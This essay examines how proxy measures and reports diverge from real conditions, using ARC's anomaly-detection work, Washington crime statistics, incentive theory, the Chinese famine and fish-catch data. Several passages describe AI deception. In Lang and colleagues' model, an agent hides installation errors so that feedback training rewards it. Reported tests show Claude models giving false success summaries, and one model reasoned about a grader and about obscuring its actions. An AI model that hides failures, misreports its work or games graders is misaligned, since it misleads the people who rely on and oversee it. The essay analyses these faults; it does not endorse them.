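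ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* turned this idea into a procedure. It starts with many cases in which a diamond appeared on camera because it was there, and works out the normal reason for the picture, roughly that light reflected off a stable arrangement of atoms. It then checks whether that reason still explains the picture in a new case. If a robber swaps in a copy between two frames of video, the image stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and matched it, so the normal reason fails, even if the copy is perfect down to the last atom. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors based on this idea on language models with planted odd behaviour. The detectors worked well on some tasks but not all.

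Applied carelessly, the test would flag any improvement that has a new cause, such as a new cancer drug making people well. Christiano (2022) accepted this point in reply to readers of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, but said that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, even if they stay healthy for a new one. For social statistics, the test should therefore apply to the links between conditions and the report, while the conditions themselves may improve for any reason.

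A fall in reported crime shows how this works. Let *N* be the number of violent offences in a year, *r* the share that victims report, and *c* the share of those reports that the police record in one of the serious categories they publish. Then

published count = *N* × *r* × *c*.

Victims in the United States do not report about 45% of violent crime to the police, according to PolitiFact, so *r* starts at 0.55. With 10,000 offences and *c* at 0.90, the published count is 4,950. The next year the count falls 20% to 3,960. Any of three histories could explain the fall.

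| What changed | *N* | *r* | *c* | Published count | What other evidence should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less crime | 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 3,960 | Fewer victims in surveys and in hospitals |
| Fewer victims report | 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 3,960 | As many victims in surveys, but fewer who told the police |
| Police downgrade offences | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 3,960 | Steady calls to the police, but more offences in minor categories |

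The published count cannot separate these histories, so other evidence is needed. Each year the US Census Bureau asks 150,000 households about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported, which gives an estimate of *N* that does not depend on *r* or *c*. HeraldNet notes that the survey shows an even sharper decline in violent crime since the early 1990s than the police figures do, which is good evidence that the long national fall was real. The survey is much weaker evidence about a single city in a single year, because only about 300 of the households would be in Washington if the bureau spread its sample evenly by population.

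The second history has no counterpart in the vault, because victims can stop calling police who never come without anyone tampering with the reports. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that a false picture looks normal only because somebody has worked to make it look that way. If the vault's camera breaks, the owners notice the blank screen, but if victims stop reporting crimes, the recorded crime rate falls. In the same way, a safety agency that loses half its inspectors will find fewer violations. Some social sensors show improvement when they fail, so a search for the person behind the false picture may find no one. The same drop in crime reports does count as tampering if the police discourage complaints, as in *What failure looks like*.

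### The test in Washington

In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington and accused the city's police of issuing "phony crime stats". Homicides had fallen by 32% from 2023 to 2024, according to police figures, and the US attorney's office had put the fall in all violent crime at 35%.

The expected history holds up well for murder. In FactCheck.org's *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), the crime-data analyst Jeff Asher called the murder figures "very reliable". They nearly matched the figures the police sent to the FBI and followed the trends in an independent archive of gun violence and in the health department's count of firearm injuries. A killing is also hard to record as a lesser offence. Asher was less confident about crime as a whole, and thought the department's public data probably overstated the decline. House Oversight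 Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) is partisan, but it also cites evidence from outside the police, including emergency-room admissions and gunshot detectors. Together, this evidence strongly suggests that violent crime did fall.

Investigators also found signs of the third history. Fox News reported that the office of Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the city, had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Pirro said that misclassification had made crime look "artificially lower" but was not criminal. According to a 554-page internal police report described by the Washington Times (2026), senior officers had reclassified hundreds of offences as lesser ones amid a "culture of fear". House Oversight Democrats dispute the scale, citing a leaked draft of the prosecutors' findings with only six errors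 in one contested category and ten in another.

So the fall was probably real and the public figures probably exaggerated it. The vault story has no such mixed case, because the diamond is either on its pedestal or gone. A reported 35% fall can be mostly a drop in crime and partly a change in how crime was recorded, so it is useful to ask how much of the fall each explains. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General did not try to answer this, as its inspection covered the department's controls, not the accuracy of past figures.

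Dishonest downgrading of offences is hard to prove because it looks so similar to honest downgrading. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the hope that sensor tampering is "weird", meaning that it works by a different mechanism from the one that normally produces the picture. Dishonest downgrading may not be weird in this sense, because reclassifying an offence is ordinary police work. Commanders told a House committee that witnesses withdraw their stories and that video sometimes shows a milder offence than the victim described. A supervisor who downgrades a robbery to please the chief may change the same entry in the same system as one who does so because the video showed a milder offence.

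The two differ in whether the category fits the facts in the officer's written account. Washington's police department once had a Staff Review Unit, outside the patrol chain of command, that compared categories with written accounts and could send reports back for correction. The department disbanded the unit around 2013, while changing its records system, and had not replaced it by the time of the inspection. In July 2026 the D.C. Office of the Inspector General recommended a permanent successor that would also compare incident reports with emergency calls. The department agreed to the new unit but not to including the call data. This is unfortunate, because a call is recorded before any police supervisor chooses a category for the offence.

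Commanders also had reasons both to underreport crime and to report it accurately. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report*, issued by its Republican majority, the chief berated commanders over rising crime and pressed them to lower the reported figures. In the Democrats' account, one commander said that a district that hides its crime loses officers to other districts. Both pressures could be real, but the risk of losing officers would matter less to a commander who expected to be demoted this month over a bad figure.

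### A diamond is one fact

Even if every figure passed the causal-history test, people could still disagree about whether their society was doing well. Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, economists who led a commission for the French government, argued in 2009 that national output was a poor guide to how people live. They described well-being in eight dimensions, including health, education, political voice and insecurity, and warned against expecting one number to sum them up.

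The problem is choosing the weights, which can determine whether a combined index rises or falls. Suppose that over ten years an index of income rises from 100 to 120, health rises from 100 to 110, and personal security falls from 100 to 80. If the three count equally, the combined index rises to about 103. If security counts for half and the others for a quarter each, it falls to 97.5. Two honest people can therefore reach opposite verdicts even though all the measurements are accurate and nobody has tampered with them. A government might pick its weights after seeing the data, which would be dishonest redefinition. Preventing this would still leave the question of which weights are right.

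The objection is sound, and it limits the vault story to the parts of welfare that people can state as facts. Christiano and colleagues thought those parts might be enough. They argued for narrow elicitation, which asks only questions with unambiguous answers, on the grounds that people who stay safe and have room to become wiser can leave the hard questions of value to their future selves. A country would need to know whether its people were alive, healthy and still able to debate how much income is worth a given loss of security, but it would not have to settle that debate today. A famine is a disaster under almost any set of weights. Borderline cases should also be rare while things go well, since by the time it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

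They also sketched how such plain facts could guide decisions about the distant future. A person compares possible versions of themselves one day from now, with honest answers about what happened to each, and picks the one to trust with the next choice. A version that has eaten is a better pick than one that has missed a meal. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and after a very long chain somebody much wiser judges the questions that nobody can judge now. Parliaments do something loosely similar when they hand power to the next parliament, which may drop the old welfare index.

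Charlie Steiner, in the discussion below *ARC's first technical report*, doubted that any judgement could be so independent of the people making it. Steiner was willing to rely on judgements that people are competent to make, but not to presume they were competent to make every judgement of interest until something went wrong. Social statistics partly support this doubt. A registrar can count deaths, but it is less clear whether a living person is healthy, and whether air pollution killed someone depends on an estimate of how long that person would have lived in cleaner air. Many political disputes are about questions like the last one. Narrow elicitation still covers the facts that would matter most in a catastrophe, but it covers less of ordinary politics than the phrase "alive and healthy" suggests.

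### What "alive and healthy" leaves out

The chain of successors begins with one person choosing for themselves, but a society has to choose for people whose interests conflict. Suppose that in a country of ten million, nine million people gain a year of life expectancy and one million lose five years. The average rises by 0.4 years, and anyone who looks only at the average will miss the loss. Asking about each group separately corrects that mistake. Someone still has to decide whether the gain justifies the loss, and more facts about who lives how long will not settle that. It also matters who picks the successor, because a majority could hand the decision, step after step, to people who have never met anyone in the losing group. Christiano and colleagues encountered a related difficulty in combining the preferences of different possible successors, which they believed could be resolved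 but did not resolve.

Slow loss of control is even harder to catch with plain questions. Christiano and colleagues placed subtle manipulation outside narrow elicitation. Their example was a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer to devote their time to making paperclips five years later. At every check in between, the viewer is alive, fed and healthy. The proposed defence is to compare this viewer with the versions of them who might have seen other advertisements. If nearly all of those versions care little for paperclips, the viewer's conclusion is suspect, even if nobody can find a fault in the reasoning behind it. ARC was unsure that this could be made to work. A society cannot rerun a decade with different advertising, but it can make a rough substitute comparison between regions that a campaign reached and regions that it missed, as long as the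 campaign has not reached everyone.

The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could pass the same daily checks, since people might stay healthy and well fed throughout. Beyond survival, ARC's argument assumes that AI systems will gather influence on people's behalf and keep it for them to use later, and that people who choose a cautious path will not become irrelevant. One loyal system could meet these conditions in the vault, but in a society somebody would have to check that they were met. Plain questions are little help here, because whether people could have decided otherwise depends on what would have happened if they had tried.

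## Why would stronger optimisation make reports better and conditions worse?

Suppose an agency has 10 units of effort to divide between real work, *s*, and presentation, *p*. Real work improves conditions. Presentation improves only the report, and could be anything from a well-chosen chart to a falsified record. Conditions are √*s*, and

report = √*s* + *k*√*p*,

where *k* measures how far presentation can lift the report. The square roots give both activities diminishing returns. The first unit of real work adds 1 to conditions, for example, while the tenth adds only 0.16.

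An agency that wants the best possible report shifts effort between real work and presentation until a little more of either would improve the report equally. Per unit of effort, extra real work adds 1/(2√*s*) and extra presentation adds *k*/(2√*p*). These are equal when *p* = *k*²*s*. Since *s* and *p* add up to 10, the split that produces the best report has *s* = 10/(1 + *k*²).

| *k* | Real work *s* | Presentation *p* | Report | Conditions |
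|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The agency works equally hard in every row. As presentation becomes more effective, the agency shifts effort from real work to presentation, so the report improves while conditions get worse. In this example, the best report multiplied by the conditions behind it is always 10, so a report twice as good means conditions half as good.

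*k* rises when staff learn how inspectors choose their samples, or get software that can try a thousand ways of presenting the same year's results. It falls when someone checks the reports, and an auditor who can remove half the effect of presentation halves *k*.

Higher stakes harm conditions in the same way as a higher *k*. Suppose staff care about conditions as well as the report, and give the report a weight of *w* and conditions a weight of 1 − *w*. They then maximise √*s* + *wk*√*p*, so they divide their effort as if presentation were only *w* times as effective. When *k* is 3 and *w* is one third, they put 5 units into real work. If the government threatens to close agencies with poor reports and *w* rises to 1, real work falls to 1 unit, even though *k* is still 3.

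Better tools don't necessarily do harm, because they may also improve real work. In the example, conditions are 2.24 when *k* = 1. If new software doubled what a given amount of real work achieves, presentation would have to become more than five times as effective before conditions fell below 2.24 again. The example therefore supports Christiano's worry only if AI improves presentation much faster than it improves real work.

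### Paying for the part that shows

An employer who expects staff to behave like this can change what earns a reward, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how. A worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer has noisy measures of some tasks and no measure of others, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each point of measured performance. The worker chooses the split that gives the highest expected pay after allowing for the burden of effort and the discomfort of an uncertain income. The employer sets the rate in advance, knowing how the worker will respond.

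One of their examples is a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills, while nobody can measure how well they think. Let *B*₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, *B*₂ the value of a little more on thinking, and *d* the effort on thinking that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. The best rate of pay for test scores is then

rate = (*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂) / (1 + cost of risk),

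where the cost of risk grows with the noise in the scores and the teacher's dislike of uncertainty. Suppose the scores have no noise at all, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1, and let *B*₁ be 2 and *B*₂ be 3. If teaching basic skills displaces nothing, the best rate is 2, which is the full value of the effort. If each hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best rate drops to 0.5. Once it displaces 40 minutes, the best rate is zero, even though the scores are perfectly accurate.

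A homeowner hiring a contractor faces a starker version of this problem. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a careless job is worthless even if it finishes on time. The contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a flat fee is the best contract under these conditions. Suppose the contractor will work 40 hours for the fee, and the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on speed and the hours spent on care. An even split gives a value of 20. A bonus for punctuality might raise the total to 50 hours, but all 50 would go into speed, and the value would be zero.

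Real people respond less sharply. A few pounds will not make a teacher who cares about pupils stop teaching them to think, so a small bonus may do only a little harm. But that care also makes flat pay workable, since flat pay works only if people do some good work without a bonus. The vault's planner doesn't meet this condition. If nobody rated its forecasts, its search would have no basis for choosing the trap over doing nothing.

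Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that their analysis also covers workers who manipulate the measure itself. They cite a 1989 case in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating. If manipulation wastes effort, the employer has to weigh that waste against the real work that a reward encourages.

They also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without drawing anyone away from the unmeasured work. For example, a government could set firm targets for its passport office but not for its child protection office, as long as the two don't share staff. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) closely links this branch of economics to the problem of specifying rewards for AI systems.

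### Leaving something out

Every measure omits something, if only because some results arrive too late to be counted. *Proxyeconomics* (Braganza, 2022) gives the example of scientific journals, whose editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate but have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has tried to repeat the study.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a powerful optimiser pursues an incomplete proxy. They describe the world as a list of attributes and assume that people want more of each. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from increasing at once, and each has a minimum value. The proxy includes only some of the attributes, and the optimiser keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

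Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the optimiser could give up a little of it, spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the process would not yet have settled.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with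 plenty of diversity and well-being, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Overall value also rises at first, because the site was short of revenue and good engagement, but then falls below its starting level. Someone who compared the two during the first half would have found that they closely matched.

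*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar curve in machine learning. As they optimised AI systems harder against a learned model of human preferences, the systems' score on that model kept rising, while their performance by a separate standard peaked and then fell. That standard was also a model standing in for human raters, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people would have thought.

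A stronger theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy eventually pushes overall value below any chosen level, however the optimiser works. The main condition is that any change to the world, continued far enough in one direction, either becomes impossible or lowers overall value without limit. This holds, for example, if each extra unit of revenue matters less as revenue grows, while the resulting loss in other attributes does not shrink. Some attribute omitted from the proxy must also be able to fall far enough.

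A proxy can also fail badly without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a proxy that rewards the right goal but also slightly rewards a useful step towards it. In its main example, reaching the goal earns the system a large reward once, after which it must wait a long time, while staying at the useful step earns a small reward every time. A system that maximises its average reward stays at that step permanently. Similarly, a charity that gave its managers a little credit for the size of its reserves might never spend them.

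### When a proxy does no harm

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the stronger theorem has less bearing on real proxies than it seems to. The theorem shows that a proxy would do great harm if the floors were low enough, but they may not be. Its main condition also requires that things can get worse without limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm even where there is a limit.

Neth replaces the condition with two simpler ones. The weaker, *Minimal Balance*, holds if the best achievable world has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. The optimiser then misses the best world, though it may still improve on the present one. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable world where that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

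One of Neth's examples has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), which count equally and cannot go below zero. Resources limit them to combinations where 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. A planner who maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. A society that started with 3 of each loses, since its total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but one that started with 2 of each gains slightly, since its total rises from 4. A crude target may therefore help a country where almost nothing works, even though it would damage one that is better off.

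A proxy can also be harmless because the omitted attribute isn't worth the resources it takes. If happiness and beauty take the same resources and people value beauty twice as much, a planner who maximises beauty alone also reaches the best total. High floors on the omitted attributes also help. If diversity and well-being on the recommendation site could not fall below 4, the optimiser would finish with an overall value of 19.7, above the starting value of 16. Lawmakers try to build such floors with minimum standards, but an inspector can enforce a standard only by measuring what the proxy left out.

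John and colleagues add that an agent must have more than one way of producing the proxy. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses piled up, they paid for tails alone. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty. If killing a wild rat had been the only way to get a tail, the scheme might have worked. In the agency example, *k* would then be zero, because only real work could improve the report.

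All these results describe where optimisation ends, but not how long it takes to get there. A proxy that would ruin a school system if pursued relentlessly for fifty years may improve it for the first ten. Neth accepts this limit and suggests that using a proxy may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard.

### A judge who sees part of the outcome

Judges may also have to guess at what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which looks at reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People pick the better of two results, and training steers the system towards what they pick. In their mathematical model, the system sees everything that happens, while the person sees only part and fills in the rest from a fixed set of beliefs. Given enough comparisons, training selects the behaviour that looks best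 to the person.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to the behaviour that is actually best. *Deceptive inflation* means the system looks better and the person overestimates its results by more on average. *Overjustification* means the person underestimates its results by less on average, but the results are worse. A doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step, is overjustifying. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must occur if a given event always looks the same to the person and the behaviour that looks best is not the behaviour that is best.

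In one example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. It has to install some drivers, which are worth 1, and may then attempt a second package. Success with the package adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The user dislikes hidden errors, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

The person sees only the log. If it lists only the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a total of 1, or failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. Suppose the person thinks these equally likely and so values such a log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4. If the package installs half the time, the three behaviours compare like this.

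| Behaviour | True value | How it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Training selects the second behaviour, which is deceptive inflation, even though the person gives even odds that a silent log hides a failure. With these numbers, honest logging looks better only if the person puts that probability above five in six.

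More suspicion would solve this problem, but it can cause the other one. Suppose the package works only one time in ten, so the agent ought to stop after the drivers, but the person is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is still worth 1, but to the person it looks like −4.4. Trying and logging the error is worth −2.5 and looks like −2.5, so training selects that. The agent attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Something similar may happen in public services after a scandal, when inspectors treat every gap in the paperwork as a cover-up and nurses spend more of each shift writing down the care they gave.

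Training can account for what the person cannot see. When Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples, the system learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the version in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command, so the system could not learn from the person's choices how much each case was worth.

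### Do AI agents claim success they did not achieve?

In the installation example, the agent can keep an error out of the log but cannot write "installed successfully" itself. Lang and colleagues set aside the case where it can. Real AI agents finish many tasks by writing a summary of what they did, and busy people often read only the summary.

To tell whether a summary is false, testers need to know what really happened, and one solution is to set a task that the model cannot do. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's tests of its Claude models, describes two sets of 500 such prompts. One set asks for work that needs a missing tool, such as running code or searching a database. The other refers to an attachment that isn't there. If a model reports the output of a program it could not run, testers know it made the output up.

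Newer models do much better on the most direct measure. The model underlying both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to figures that Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, took from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Because 65.2% is so high, the test probably encouraged dishonesty, so the comparison between models is more informative than either figure is as an estimate of dishonesty in ordinary work. *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment tests on Claude Mythos Preview, also reports dramatic reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

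The improvement does not extend to every kind of honesty. The MASK benchmark measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. Mythos Preview stayed honest 95.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6, but those two had scored lower than earlier models. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state a falsehood when it judged the harm to be low. This is a different fault from falsely claiming to have finished a job, but both matter to anyone who relies on an agent's reports.

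The problem is less clear-cut in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's account of 886 real sessions inside the company, which identified six recurring kinds of failure. In these sessions, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The sessions show what goes wrong in practice, but not how often. In broader automated tests, Anthropic rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

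Low rates are good news only if testers catch most of the false claims. According to *Section 4a*, Mythos Preview occasionally reasoned about how a grader would score its work, and even about obscuring what it had done, without any of this appearing in its written reasoning. Such cases are rare, but a test based on what the grader can see would miss them. Researchers can look for them by examining the network's internal activity, which is a better check than rereading the summary.

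Lower rates of false reporting may also lead people to check less. Suppose an office receives 2,000 summaries a month from its agents, of which 65.2% are false, and staff check half of them. About 650 false summaries get through. The office then switches to a model whose summaries are false 4.6% of the time, gives it ten times as much work, and checks one summary in fifty. About 900 false summaries now get through, more than before despite the much lower rate.

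### Measurers who respond and judges who learn

The models above leave out much of what people do when a measure starts to fail. In them, the employer sets a rate of pay once, the recommendation site keeps the same proxy forever, and the person reading the log never becomes more suspicious. In practice, ministries change their targets and readers learn to discount what they read.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the proxy should include the attributes that would add the most value for the resources they use. On the recommendation site, those are the attributes in shortest supply, so revenue and engagement quality were the right targets at the start, when both were at 1. Once all four attributes reach 5, trading one for another adds no value, and the optimiser should stop. If it has already passed that point, the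 designers should target diversity and well-being instead.

Following this rule guarantees improvement as long as the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Changing the proxy over time while also banning the optimiser from affecting anything outside the current proxy works even better, and eventually leads to the best achievable state.

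Neth points out that this requires knowledge that people lacked, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. To pick the right attributes, they would have to measure all of them and know how much each one matters. Neth makes the more modest suggestion that people pursue the best proxy available, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better one. This only requires them to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much.

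Even that can be hard, because the damage may appear years later, or people may blame the effects of a new target on a drought that arrived in the same year. On the recommendation site, overall value is about the same just before and just after its peak. Designers who survey their users once a year could miss the peak if the optimiser moves from before it to past it within six months.

Judges can resist deception better if they learn how the agent behaves. Lang and colleagues showed that the gap between how things look and how they are disappears for an ideal judge who knows exactly how the agent behaves. In the installation example, a person who learns that the agent always hides its errors will treat a silent log as a certain failure and value it at −5. An open failure is worth −4, so honesty now looks better. Actual judges never know an agent's behaviour that well, and the agent may change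 its behaviour once they work it out.

Conditions may also fail to improve even when the ministry knows that a report is inflated. The agency with a *k* of 3 produces a report of 10, of which 1 comes from real work and 9 from presentation. A ministry that has learned this subtracts 9 from every report and correctly concludes that conditions stand at 1. If the agency put all 10 units into real work, its report would be 3.16, and the ministry would still subtract 9 and estimate conditions at −5.84. The agency therefore keeps spending nine tenths of its effort on presentation, even though this doesn't mislead the ministry. To change that, the ministry would have to inspect the work itself or make less depend on the report.

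## Have official reports looked good while conditions got worse?

Readers who discount an inflated report can still be badly wrong if they don't know how inflated it is. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, China's vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao Zedong an estimate of that year's grain harvest. He knew that local officials exaggerated and allowed for it, but he still arrived at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. A later recalculation put the harvest at about 200 million. Over the next three years, between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the deadliest famine in history.

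The famine is one of four well-documented cases in which official reports looked good while conditions got worse. The others concern the world's fish, a hospital in the English Midlands and the Afghan army. The cases differ enormously in scale, but in each one the gap between the reports and actual conditions lasted for years, and somebody gained from it.

### Grain in China

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China quickly. Farms merged into huge communes, and about 41 million people left farm work within a year. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how Mao punished leaders who urged caution and promoted those who cheered him on. Local officials then competed to announce record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June a commune in Henan claimed 2,015 jin of wheat per mu (a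 jin is half a kilogram, and a mu is about a fifteenth of a hectare). By September the highest claim for rice was 60,437 jin per mu, or roughly 450 tonnes a hectare, dozens of times what a good modern farm produces.

All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' table reported more grain than they had grown. Shandong harvested 12.3 million tonnes and reported 50 million. Jilin, which exaggerated the least, harvested 5.3 million and reported 6 million.

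China's leaders believed enough of this to act on it. They worried about what to do with the surplus, and officials said in a statement that they looked forward to growing food on only a third of the farmland, with trees on another third and the rest lying fallow. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. The state also took more grain from the villages and exported a net 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) estimate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that the average person needed 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth. At that rate, the exports would have fed about 22 million people for a year.

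In China the false picture helped to cause the shortage, whereas in the vault it only hides the theft. The harvest fell by 15% in 1959, from about 200 million tonnes to 170 million. At the previous year's yield, the 12 million hectares that farmers stopped sowing would have produced nearly 19 million tonnes, more than half of the loss. The true share is probably smaller, because farmers tend to give up their worst land first and some fields lay idle for lack of workers.

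The official corrections did not help much. In 1959 the government cut its published figure for the 1958 harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, which was still a quarter too high. It later announced 270 million for 1959, which was nearly 60% too high. The revised figures showed the harvest growing by 8% in 1959, when it actually shrank by 15%.

Some people abroad noticed that the figures made no sense. Time magazine pointed out that city dwellers had their grain rations cut just after the reported record harvest. Jones and Poleman (1962), in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China*, rejected the official claims and put the harvests at 210 million tonnes in 1958 and 192 million in 1959, much closer to the truth. But they did not see the famine, and their estimate of the total crop could not show who had been left without grain. They marvelled that imports of five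 or six million tonnes in 1961 had been enough to prevent widespread discontent, when well over ten million people had already starved.

### Was Beijing deceived?

Fan and colleagues tried to find out who knew about the famine, and when, by following two flows of grain. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province, and provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. If officials at either level knew where the famine was worst, their decisions should reflect it.

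In 1959 and 1960, the provinces with the worst famine sold more grain back to their villages, so provincial officials evidently knew. Beijing did not start taking less grain from those provinces until 1961. It had taken less from provinces with poor harvests during the floods of 1954 and 1956, so it was capable of responding. Fan and colleagues conclude that for two years the central government did not know how bad the famine was.

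The test is ingenious, but it measures only Beijing's actions, and leaders who knew about the deaths and accepted them would have left the same pattern. The cut in sowing is better evidence that Beijing was deceived, because a government that accepted famine for the sake of industry might go on exporting grain but would have no reason to plant less of it. This argument works for 1959, when the leaders were deceived, but less well for 1960, when they seem to have helped to deceive themselves. By then Beijing had received a few reports of shortages, told local officials to deal with them, and accepted the officials' assurances that they had done so. Mao had also purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the false harvest reports.

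Meng and colleagues think that false reports are only part of the explanation. By their estimate, villages kept enough grain in 1959 to give each person an average of 2,329 calories a day, nearly three times what people needed to stay alive. The famine therefore depended on how the grain was distributed among regions, and it was worst in those that grew the most food per person. They argue that this happened because the state set each region's deliveries in advance, using old harvest figures, and did not adjust them when the harvest failed.

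Their example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of grain to survive. Four years in five are normal, and in the fifth both regions lose 20% of their crop. The government sets deliveries so that each place averages about 134 tonnes, and then sticks to them.

| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
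| Fixed delivery | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Left to eat in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left to eat in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, there are 336 tonnes of food and only 300 are needed, but region A starves even though it grows the most. In the example, this happens without anyone lying. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. False reports would make the famine worse by raising the harvest that planners expect.

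Fixed deliveries may even have been a defence against false reports. Local leaders had often understated their harvests to keep more grain at home, and a quota that doesn't depend on this year's report gives them no reason to do so. But such a quota also stays the same when leaders honestly report a disastrous harvest.

The gap between official reports and actual conditions closed when people went to look. In October 1960 Mao learned of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died. He sent colleagues into the provinces and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961. That year the government imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain and sent relief to the worst areas. By Fan and colleagues' count, deaths fell from about ten million in 1960 to about two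 million in 1961. The same relief could have saved millions of people if it had come a year earlier. The public learned the truth much later, because China published almost no regular statistics for the next two decades.

### Fish that existed on paper

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization compiles world fish catch figures from government reports. Those figures showed the catch growing by roughly 330,000 tonnes a year from 1988. In 2001 Reg Watson and Daniel Pauly, fisheries scientists at the University of British Columbia, concluded that it had actually been shrinking at about the same rate. When they left out the Peruvian anchoveta, whose numbers swing widely with the climate, they found a decline of 660,000 tonnes a year.

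China accounted for more of the correction than any other country. *The Marine Fisheries of China* (Watson, Pang and Pauly, 2001) reports that the country's official marine catch nearly doubled from 7.7 million tonnes in 1993 to 15 million in 1998. There were already good reasons to doubt these figures. Chinese government reports had warned of overfishing since 1979. Cutlassfish, one of the main species caught, shrank from an average of 21.5 centimetres in 1959 to 15.6 in 1999. If the official catches were right, China's coastal waters were nearly as productive as those off Peru, where cold, nutrient-rich currents feed one of the world's largest fisheries.

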